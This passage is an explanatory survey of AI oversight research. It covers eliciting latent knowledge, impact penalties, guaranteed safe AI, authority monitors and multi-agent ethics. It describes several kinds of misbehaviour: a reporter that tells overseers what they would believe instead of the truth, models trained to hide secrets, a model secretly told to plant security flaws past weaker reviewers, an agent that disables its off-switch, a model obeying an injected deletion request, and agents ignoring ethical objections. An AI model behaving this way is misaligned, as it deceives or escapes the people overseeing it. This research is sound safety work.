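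To show how it could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a diagram in which nodes stand for facts and arrows show which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. Real neural networks are much messier, but the authors think a good training method should at least work in a case this simple. A very small net for the vault might be:

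actions → picture over the lens → video

actions → diamond in the room → video

Suppose the AI covers the lens by a method no person would recognize, and a thief takes the diamond. The predictor understands the method and puts the chance that the diamond is gone at 98 per cent. A person watching the video begins by thinking there is a 90 per cent chance that the diamond will stay. She sees nothing odd in the actions, so she puts the chance that something is covering the lens at 1 in 1,000. A covered lens always shows the diamond, and an uncovered one shows the truth. Once she has seen the diamond on the screen, her probability that it is in the room is

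0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 99.99%

A reporter could answer in two ways. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's net that represents the diamond and reports the diamond's predicted state, so it answers no. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and answers yes.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? Direct translator | Is the diamond there? Human simulator | Can people use it for training? |
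|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief visibly hangs a picture over the lens and takes the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| The AI covers the lens undetectably and a thief takes the diamond | No | Yes | No |

Training rewards both reporters equally, because they differ only in the case that people can't label. More examples like the first three won't change that. If people mislabel some of the easy cases, the human simulator copies their mistakes and earns *more* reward than the direct translator.

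If the reporter is a human simulator, it gives reassuring answers about any plan that would fool people, so the search is as likely as before to choose such a plan. The reporter needn't be hostile to do this, since it may just be an accurate model of what people would believe. An overseer who examined it for an intention to deceive might find as little as she would in Soares's story about the bacterium.

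### Better data and better penalties

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible world where it fails. A single coherent failure is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely. The paper sets a stricter standard than engineers usually do because a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

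The builder first proposes better training data, in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then reveals what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of three and uses one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong in training. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 will get it right, but will still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

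The builder next gives people AI assistants, perhaps trained through debates between AI systems, to help them learn that physics. The breaker replies that a system that explains its subject may cost much more to train than one that only predicts. A future version of AlphaFold might be far cheaper than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A predictor trained for the same money would therefore still rely on things that people and their assistants don't know. Spending more on the assistants is possible, but the goal is a method that adds little to the cost of an unsafe system.

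Perhaps the training could instead penalize the human simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world, so a penalty on complicated reporters might get rid of it. This works if translating from the predictor's net is simple, but if the net is huge and strange, translation could be more complicated than imitating a person.

A penalty on slow reporters has a similar problem and a second one. A thief might first tamper with the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he controls the camera, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe. Finding out whether he actually takes it would require more computation, so the penalty favors a reporter that answers before finding out.

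"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents consistency checks as more promising. Suppose two cases are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in one and just out of sight in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when people could have seen it looks suspicious. If the training compares enough cases, giving consistent false answers might take more work than telling the truth. But the paper could not rule out a reporter that learns to pass the checks.

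At the end of 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of enough progress within a year to change the whole picture. ARC then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training methods that would survive the known counterexamples. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists the counterexamples, including one in which no action after the tampering would ever reveal that anything was wrong. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that a method would have to look inside the model.

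### When the system has no word for "diamond"

The small net above had a node for "diamond in the room", so the direct translator only had to look it up. A real predictor might not have one. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that records what is at each position in space. A translator could easily check every position in the vault for a diamond. Counting the people in a room from a model of fundamental physics would be harder, because the translator would have to identify atoms from fields, molecules from atoms, and people from molecules.

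A predictor could also work at too high a level, forecasting what a society will do from general principles that never mention what any individual wants. The most worrying mismatches, according to the paper, have no simple description, because the predictor's internal computation doesn't divide into concepts a person would recognize.

Matching the two sets of concepts is called *ontology identification*, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. When ARC announced the report, it described learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. Searching for any mapping that gives sensible answers may produce the human simulator, because its answers are very sensible.

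The paper compares this to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But once we had it and could watch it run, we might find the part that corresponds to chairs and tables within a few years, and it might then be obvious that we were right. The paper treats this as only partly reassuring, because it doesn't explain *how* we would know.

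This problem may rarely arise in practice, since language models learn from human writing and are likely to acquire human concepts. That is only partly reassuring, because the human simulator needs those concepts too. A model could understand very well what people mean by "diamond", use that understanding to predict what they will say, and still plan in quite different terms.

### Which questions would be enough

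The task is easier if the system has to answer only a few kinds of question. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* mostly aims for *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, so the system doesn't have to teach them new concepts, and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands the situation.

An appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" imagines that Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10 and he says 7. Unknown to her, tiny machines in his brain affected the choice. The paper would accept "chance" as an explanation, because Alice had no better explanation for an ordinary 7. Then she asks him for the capital of France, and he says Paris. This time she has a better explanation, that he learned it and remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and is producing the word, it is plainly false that he said "Paris"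 because he learned it at school. The reporter only has to avoid confirming the ordinary explanation when it is wrong, and doesn't have to describe the machine.

An overseer could use this to judge a plan. Suppose the predicted video shows people going about their lives who appear safe and happy. The ordinary explanation is that they are safe and happy and the camera is working. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, machines built to look like people, or actors. Or the people might be real, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The overseer needs the reporter to identify whether the ordinary explanation is correct.

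The paper suggests that this might be enough because getting a good future is rather like protecting the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases matter less than one might expect, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. An overseer can therefore reject a plan when the answer is unclear.

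This also partly answers Wentworth's story about the fusion generator, whose inventor never thought to ask about bombs. A person who hasn't thought of bombs can still ask whether the people in her city will be alive in ten years. She would get a useful answer if the predictor correctly predicted what people would do with the design over those ten years.

For longer periods the authors suggest a chain of delegation. The overseer doesn't try to say how good the distant future would be under each plan. She compares the people she might be tomorrow and picks the one she would most like to put in charge. If she would get her dinner under one plan and miss it under another, she will probably pick the version of herself who has eaten. That person, H₁, chooses H₂ in the same way, and so on:

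H₁ → H₂ → H₃ → … → H(limit)

The AI predicts all these choices and rates each plan by how much the last person in the chain would like it. Nobody in the chain has to judge more than a short step, but the people near the end may understand things that the overseer can't. The AI doesn't need to know their opinions in detail. It can guess that they would rather not be powerless, and keep their options open until they decide what they want.

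All this assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe while an AI gathers influence on their behalf, that people don't mind waiting, and that both they and the AI can reason sensibly about the situation. Small errors could also build up. If each daily step had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of getting through ten years without such a failure would be only about 3 per cent. The argument for accepting the risk of error is that people already live this way, making choices every day that affect who will be choosing tomorrow.

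"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also acknowledges a gap in narrow elicitation. Suppose the overseer watches a ten-second advertisement, brilliantly designed by someone who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later she devotes her life to making paperclips, and nothing ever looked wrong. Narrow elicitation won't warn her, because she had no particular expectation about how an advertisement would affect her values, so for her the effect counts as chance. This is close to Wei Dai's worry about help that changes what people want.

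Their tentative solution is to consider what would have happened otherwise. She could have seen any of many advertisements and had no preference between them. In nearly all of those possible worlds, her later self thinks a life of making paperclips is a bad idea, so the AI should give little weight to the version of her who disagrees. But the average can be wrong. If most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, averaging over atmospheres would make mad judgments look wise. The AI would need to favor conditions like those people are adapted to. It would also have to answer questions about what would have happened, and the authors aren't sure that a solution to narrow elicitation would provide those answers.

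### What the 2026 theorems prove

For several years the argument about the two reporters had no agreed mathematical form. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it with *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the reward it gets.

In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody has measured the sunshine, but it affects these measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess about it. The developers can't reward the AI for guessing correctly, because they don't know the answer either. The diagram therefore has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and none from sunshine to the reward.

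They keep the true diagram of the world separate from the agent's own. If someone asks about a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is *truthful* when *Y* really is *y*. It is *honest* when

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible value *y*′, using the probabilities in the agent's own model. An honest answer, in other words, is the agent's best guess.

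They call an agent *robustly capable* if it earns as much reward as possible across the whole range of situations under consideration. They prove, roughly, that:

- if a capable enough agent has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones;
- if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will give the evaluator's answers and not its own;
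- even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may still be an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided that the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere else and the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training.

The result about mistakes covers only mistakes the agent can learn. The agent can't learn anything from an engineer's occasional misclicks, but if the engineer always overlooks the same kind of bug, the agent can learn this and get more reward by overlooking it too. The result about perfect feedback applies even to an engineer who labels every training example correctly. An AI that learns from those labels might learn to recognize correct code, or it might learn to recognize code that this engineer would call correct. The two would behave differently only on a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

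The title is stronger than the theorems, which don't show that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible or how likely training is to produce a simulator. The theorem about perfect feedback also doesn't apply to a method that favors honest agents for some reason other than their behavior in training. Such a method might use interpretability, or might rely on a tendency of neural networks to learn simpler rules, if honesty is the simpler rule. The theorems are too optimistic in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the problem of matching concepts. The theorems do show that careful labeling isn't guaranteed to be enough, as ARC suspected in its prize announcement.

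### Getting models to reveal what they know

A direct translator is possible only if the model represents the truth somewhere even when its answer is wrong. Some evidence for this comes from 2023, when Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in particular contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. They then used *probes*, simple programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) summarizes the experiment as showing that the middle layers of these networks often represented knowledge independently of the final answer. But the researchers had created the errors themselves, so they knew what the probes should find.

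In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model had a secret word, such as "gold", and gave hints about it without ever saying it. Another followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. A third gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man in another version, while claiming not to know the user's sex. A second, smaller AI then had to guess the secret with the help of various techniques.

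The researchers got the best results by writing the beginning of the model's reply, with words like "My secret is:", and letting it continue. They also had some success by getting it to write the user's side of the conversation, where its habit of secrecy might not apply. Reading the model's internal activity also consistently helped the guesser, but not as much.

This is encouraging for models that have learned to withhold information, but less informative about the human simulator, which isn't hiding anything in the same sense. If someone began its answer with "In fact, the diamond is", it would presumably finish the sentence the way a person watching the video would. The secrets were also short facts that people already had words for, and the guesser knew what kind of secret to look for, whereas an overseer who can't check a plan may not.

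*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment that addresses the two reporters more directly. The researchers think a model may learn to please whoever is judging it, so during training they tell the model how good its judge is. After training, they tell it that the judge is excellent and hope that it will act accordingly.

In one test, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one. The prompt described *s*, which represented how easily the judge could be misled. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so with some judges the model earned more by agreeing with a wrong answer than by rejecting it. Afterwards the researchers told the model that *s* was 0, a value not used in training.

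The model's accuracy averaged 74 per cent across nine training runs, compared with about 52 per cent for models that got the same rewards without the description. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the judges, accuracy was 48 per cent, so the extra text alone didn't explain the gain. The method worked in six of the runs, but in the other three the model went on agreeing with users much as it had before training.

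In another test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent without the labels. Before training on the slanted articles, the model was even-handed 82 per cent of the time. The grader was an AI from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, and the researchers treat the result as only a rough indication.

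They present both tests as small demonstrations. The addition test is much easier than the SmartVault. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model earned more reward by correcting the user than by agreeing, so its training already included judges who preferred the truth. With the vault, no judge in training can detect the best tampering. A model told to imagine a perfect judge might answer as if that judge had all the predictor's information, or as if the judge were a very attentive person watching the video, and the people training it couldn't tell which.

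### Honest answers and false beliefs

If somebody solved these problems and built a perfect direct translator, the overseer could find out what the system believes, but those beliefs could still be false. Friedl and colleagues use two football referees to illustrate the difference between what a system believes and what is true.

Two referees each rely on assistants at the side of the pitch to decide whether a player is offside. The first referee's assistants are right 99 per cent of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but wrong, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second referee's assistants are never wrong, but he is convinced that somebody has bribed them, so he sincerely overrules a correct call.

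The definition of honesty requires an agent to give its best guess, so a predictor that saw a 40 per cent chance of theft would be honest if it answered that the diamond would still be there. An overseer would do better to ask for the probability. Under well-known scoring rules, forecasters do best by giving their real probabilities, but the people applying the rules have to find out afterwards what happened, which they can't do if the tampering is undetectable.

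Even real probabilities are only as accurate as the model they come from, and the system that wrongly believed the well was safe would put the risk at zero. More capable systems should make fewer mistakes like the suspicious referee's, and the theorem about capable agents implies that their best guesses will be right if they have enough information. But sometimes the information doesn't exist yet. If a new drug will harm people in ten years, the data available when the overseer has to decide may show no sign of it.

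## Judging a plan's effects without the system's word

Honest answers can be wrong, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee honest ones. Researchers have therefore also looked for rules that an overseer could apply regardless of the system's goals or answers. One idea is to limit how much a system may change the world while carrying out its task.

### Penalizing large changes

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) assume that designers will sometimes give a system the wrong goal. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, for example, the designers can correct its goal, but if it has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Turner et al. want the robot to stay able to do whatever job the designers later decide they should have given it.

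Nobody knows in advance what that job will be, so their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a list of other goals as stand-ins. The system never pursues these auxiliary goals. It only estimates how well it could. Write Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) for how well it expects to do at auxiliary goal *i* if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then devotes itself to that goal. Write Qᵢ(*s*, ∅) for how well it expects to do if it first does nothing for one step. The penalty is

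penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Instead of its ordinary reward *R*(*s*, *a*), the system then receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)

where a larger λ makes it more cautious.

Suppose the factory owner's system has three auxiliary goals, and that plan A is certain to contaminate the village well. The table gives invented figures for how well the system could achieve each goal.

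| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After plan A | After plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottling water | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Growing vegetables | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Making furniture | 20 | 20 | 18 |

The penalty is 50 + 20 + 0 = 70 for plan A and 2 for plan B. Dividing by 100, the sum of the figures for doing nothing, scales these to 0.70 and 0.02. If the ordinary reward is the savings in thousands of dollars, A scores 100 − 0.70λ and B scores 60 − 0.02λ. The system therefore chooses B when λ is 100 (58 to 30) and A when λ is 50 (65 to 59).

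This system avoids contaminating the well because clean water is useful for several things it might have been asked to do, so nobody had to tell it that the well mattered. Turner and colleagues tested the idea in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares, where a system might bump into a person or push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it back out. They generated the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behavior.

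The penalty helps much less if plan A has only a 2 per cent chance of contaminating the well. The system's expected results for the three goals are then 49, 29.6 and 20, and the penalty falls to 1.4. This is smaller than the penalty for plan B, which is certain to disrupt the furniture business slightly, so the system won't choose B at any value of λ. If the system wrongly believes that the well is safe, the penalty for A is zero. The overseer therefore still depends on the system's predictions, even though she doesn't have to trust anything it tells her.

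Turner and colleagues penalize a system for becoming better able to pursue other goals, as well as for becoming less able, because a system that avoids being switched off can pursue almost any goal better than one that is off. In their test with an off-switch, a version penalized only for losses in ability disabled the switch, while a version penalized for both gains and losses left it alone.

The full version also had to compare outcomes further ahead than the formula does. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step the system stays on, with each step counting for 0.996 times as much as the one before. People will switch the system off after two steps unless it stops them. Disabling the switch now is worth 1 ÷ 0.004 = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. Turner and colleagues fix this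 by comparing what happens if the system does nothing for several more steps after either choice.

### Leaving room for future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a system extra reward for future tasks it could still complete, because people may later want it to do something else in the same place. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can't put flowers in the vase later. A task that would take *n* steps is worth γⁿ, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.99 and arranging the flowers would take ten steps, that task is worth about 0.90 while the vase is intact and nothing once it is broken.

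A simpler rule would reward the system for being able to put everything back as it was. But making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a system asked to make one would lose this reward as soon as it broke an egg. The rule would then give it no further reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire. A reward for keeping future tasks possible would still discourage the fire, because a burnt kitchen rules out many more tasks than a broken egg.

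The extra reward can also make a system interfere with other people. In one gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Since the system might one day have a task that involves the sushi, it takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with a *baseline*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. If a task would take *n* steps from the system's actual situation and *n*′ steps from the baseline situation, and nothing in the world happens by chance, its value is

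γ^max(*n*, *n*′)

The system gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been by default. It can ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway, such as those involving sushi that someone has eaten.

With exact calculations, the version with a baseline left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the worlds where the researchers could run it. It was less reliable when a neural network estimated the values. In the hardest puzzle, which had three boxes that could get stuck, it then caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for a system without the extra reward.

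The choice of baseline affects what the system has reason to do. Suppose a system opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the system closes the door behind it. If it compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, then once the door is open it has no reason to close it, because the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the system's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues had avoided that comparison because a system that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might put the vase back afterwards, so that the world ends up as if it had never acted.

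Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. It could cause a disaster if the agent runs a power grid. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to represent what happens by default rather than what is safe, and they leave open how to choose it.

### Adjusting the penalty from experience

If λ is too low, a penalty has little effect, and if it is too high, the system hardly does anything. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ as the system works. They also replace the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers, which may themselves be AI models. If overseer *i* gives action *a* the score *q*ᵢ(*a*), and *a*₀ is a safe fallback, the rule picks the action with the highest value of

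*U*(*a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|

where *U* is the system's own rating. After each action someone reports a loss ℓ, for example 1 if it did harm and 0 if it didn't, and λ changes by

η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 5 per cent and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that in the long run the average loss is no higher than α, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

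The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude model wrote three possible fixes for each one, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten copies of a weaker Claude model then reviewed each fix, and each copy also saw four random files from the project. When the researchers always used the most thorough fix, 55 per cent of the fixes contained a planted flaw and 29 per cent solved the problem. With a target of 5 per cent, 5.0 per cent contained a planted flaw, but only 14.3 per cent solved the problem. Always using the most minimal fix, which never contained a planted flaw, would have solved 12.0 per cent of the problems.

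The weaker models did constrain a stronger one, but it did only about half as much useful work. The reviewers don't deserve all the credit for hitting the target. The proof requires only that their scores for every other action differ at least slightly from their scores for the fallback. Poor reviewers would also keep the harm down to the target, because the rule would choose the fallback more often.

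The method also needs someone to find out when harm has happened. The researchers knew which fixes were flawed because they had planted the flaws, but an overseer watching the SmartVault's misleading camera would record no loss. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal.

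### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want an AI system to come with a proof that it is safe, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will do harm. They think tests alone can't provide this. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a mistake probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles under the same conditions, but other drivers might change those conditions by driving more aggressively once they got used to such cars. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before engineers had a deeper theory of how bridges work.

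The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an inspectable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For the factory, the world model would describe how waste moves through the ground. The specification might say that the chance of contaminating drinking water must stay below one in a million. The verifier would then try to prove that plan A meets it.

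This would be very useful for a plan that no one can follow, because a computer could check the proof, as it can with a theorem. People could even accept a proof from a system they distrusted. But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, such as an old mine shaft that leads to the well. Then

P(contamination) ≤ P(model is wrong) + P(contamination if model is right)

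which is about 1 per cent, even though the proof says one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. If engineers don't know how fast a chemical moves through clay, for example, the model can assume the fastest plausible speed. They also allow several world models at once. But it is hard to be cautious about an effect that nobody has thought of. To rule out Wentworth's fusion disaster, the model would have to include people who read the design of a generator and work out how to turn it into a bomb.

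### Meeting an intent and being safe

A proof can also fail to protect people if the specification leaves them out. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI researchers make this kind of mistake when they treat alignment as a form of safety. In engineering, a *system requirement* is something a system must do to satisfy the people it is built for, while *safety* means that the system doesn't harm people, property or the environment. Khlaaf classifies alignment with human values and intentions as a system requirement because those values and intentions describe what people want from a system.

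In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car has a system requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet it by cutting in front of a cyclist. Under a separate safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. Engineers derive the safety requirement by asking what could go wrong when the car does exactly what its designers intended.

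If the owner doesn't care about the villagers, her system can serve her faithfully and still choose plan A, so the danger comes from the intent itself. Khlaaf argues that even if people aligned the system with everyone's interests instead of hers, someone would still have to look for unexpected hazards, because well-intentioned specifications lead to them too.

Engineers need to know where a system will operate to look for hazards. Khlaaf proposes defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work properly. This is easier for a car than for a general-purpose AI model. Khlaaf says that general models have so many possible uses that assessing their safety has become intractable without such limits. An overseer could make the task easier by approving an agent only for a particular job in a particular place, but if the agent is allowed to use any means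 to do the job, it could still create hazards well beyond those she had considered.

### Staying within granted authority

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, propose a criterion that needs far less knowledge of the future. They call an action aligned if it passes three tests:

- it accomplishes what the user intended;
- it uses no more authority than the user granted;
- it isn't under the control of a malicious request or of instructions that an outsider has slipped into the material the agent reads.

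The first test is about the user's intent, not the agent's. An agent that secretly hated its user would pass if it did the job, stayed within its permissions and took orders from nobody else.

Li and Zhao think that training models to refuse harmful requests is a poor way to make agents safe. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them, so a model can learn to recognize them. But a command to delete a user's account may be routine or disastrous, depending on who authorized it, and it looks the same either way. In an experiment they cite, a model was reading material that contained a hidden request to delete an account, supposedly to test the feature. The original model refused, but a version with extra training against such attacks obeyed in 78 per cent of similar cases, apparently because the request contained none of the suspicious words it had learned to look for.

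Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Li and Zhao cite an earlier study in which frontier models used only the authority they needed, from start to finish, on fewer than 15 per cent of requests. Tools with broad powers often require fewer details, so an agent can more easily use a tool that works on a whole account than one that requires it to specify a folder.

Their remedy is a monitor outside the model. If auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* uses and *A* is the authority that the user granted, the monitor checks whether

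auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*

that is, whether everything in auth(*a*) is also in *A*. It also checks where the instruction came from, and can then allow the action, narrow it or refer it to a person. Li and Zhao conclude that training can't install this kind of safety, because the model never sees what the user authorized. That seems too strong, since a developer can write the permissions into the model's instructions. But a model may ignore its instructions, and an outside monitor would block the action anyway.

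This is one of the more practical ideas for an uncheckable plan, because a monitor can detect that an agent lacks permission to delete a file without anyone knowing the reason for the deletion. However, much of the harm in earlier examples came from actions the agents were permitted to take. The agents that disturbed each other's work on Bun were using commands that Sumner hadn't yet banned. The factory system may be authorized to choose how the factory disposes of its waste. The owner could forbid anything that endangers the well, but then the monitor would have to predict plan A's effect on it. Li and Zhao's list of unsolved problems includes how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how to pass it on when one agent gives work to another.

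### Hindsight and the time horizon

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026), Gerrit Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, doubts that either intentions or consequences can provide a general test of alignment. Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would probably have counted as aligned, given what people knew and wanted then. If transformers later contributed to terrible harm, the system would count as misaligned under a test based on eventual results, although nothing about it had changed.

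He also asks when the test should end. What looks like a useful invention after one year might look like a catastrophe after fifty. A bad system may also happen to do no harm. He wants people to judge a system by a target they fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time.

This is a good objection to waiting to see what happens before deciding whether a system was aligned. It is weaker when an overseer has to approve or reject a plan now, because under a consequence-based criterion the overseer judges the plan by its *expected* effects. Hindsight can also distort judgments about intentions. Großmann points out that almost any harmful result can later be described as "unintended" if nobody wrote down the intention in advance.

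The overseer still needs a time horizon, and some methods choose one without saying so. Turner and colleagues usually made each step count for 0.996 times as much as the one before. If a step were a day, a side effect that began in ten years would have a weight of

0.996³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000004

A drug that harmed people ten years after its release would incur almost no penalty. The designers could use a number closer to 1, but the judgment would then depend heavily on predictions about the distant future.

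### Predicting an open world

Großmann's more serious objection is that those predictions require an accurate model of a world that keeps changing. He gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that asks an AI system to improve how a protein binds to something else. The work looks harmless. Later a new disease appears that depends on a very similar interaction, and the same knowledge could help someone make the disease worse. The overseer couldn't have considered a disease that didn't exist when she approved the work.

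Plans can also change the evidence people use to judge them. Großmann describes a study of software that tells police where to patrol. Police observe more crime where they patrol more, so the software sends still more police there. The study showed that this loop can keep escalating even when the recorded crime accurately reflects the true rate wherever police are present. An overseer who looked only at the crime records might think the software was working well.

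He raises the same objection to guaranteed safe AI. A proof could still be very useful for a closed chemical plant, which is much easier to model than a national economy. But the objection implies that proofs will probably be least available for the ambitious plans that people find hardest to check.

### Can anyone compute whether a plan is harmful?

Großmann cites a result by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no computer program can detect every harmful plan. For sufficiently expressive systems, deciding while the system runs whether an action will cause harm is *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can give the right answer in every case.

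Suppose an agent proposes to run a certain program and open a floodgate when it finishes. The plan is harmful if and only if the program eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will finish. A perfect detector of harmful plans could be used to determine this, so no such detector can exist.

But the overseer doesn't need to judge every possible plan. If the program only counts to ten, anyone can see that it will finish and that she should reject the plan. She could also use a checker that labels each plan "safe", "harmful" or "can't tell", and reject every plan not labeled "safe". The "safe" labels can always be correct, but she will also reject some harmless plans, and if the checker is too weak, she may reject nearly all the useful ones. The checker could be more useful if she required agents to write plans in a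 form it can handle. Großmann agrees that worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings.

Undecidability also doesn't give her a reason to judge intentions instead. According to Großmann, another paper proves that it is also undecidable whether a system that can carry out any computation has a given alignment property across all possible inputs. So she can check intentions, like effects, only in particular cases.

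### Groups of well-behaved agents

So far the overseer has judged one system at a time. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with groups of agents built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

Ten of the twelve tasks involved giving business advice and were based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client wanted to make a regional bank larger and more profitable, which a real lender had done by discriminating against some borrowers. In the groups, agents worked as managers, specialists and interns and emailed each other. The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection where false stories attracted more views. The other decided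 which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

With Claude Opus 4.1, groups generally did better than single agents at the business goals and worse on ethics. For the business advice, an AI grader scored ethics from 1 to 7 using principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Single agents also refused more often, which the grader scored highly, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the refusals. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38.

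The transcripts suggest why. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their work without considering ethics. Some agents emailed their objections to colleagues, who ignored the objections and then left the objectors out of later emails. In one of the software groups, an agent had written a fairly balanced way of ranking articles but approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation.

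The effect varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for business advice and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for news recommendations. The two OpenAI models tested showed no consistent gap, though one scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone and the other had trouble following the email format.

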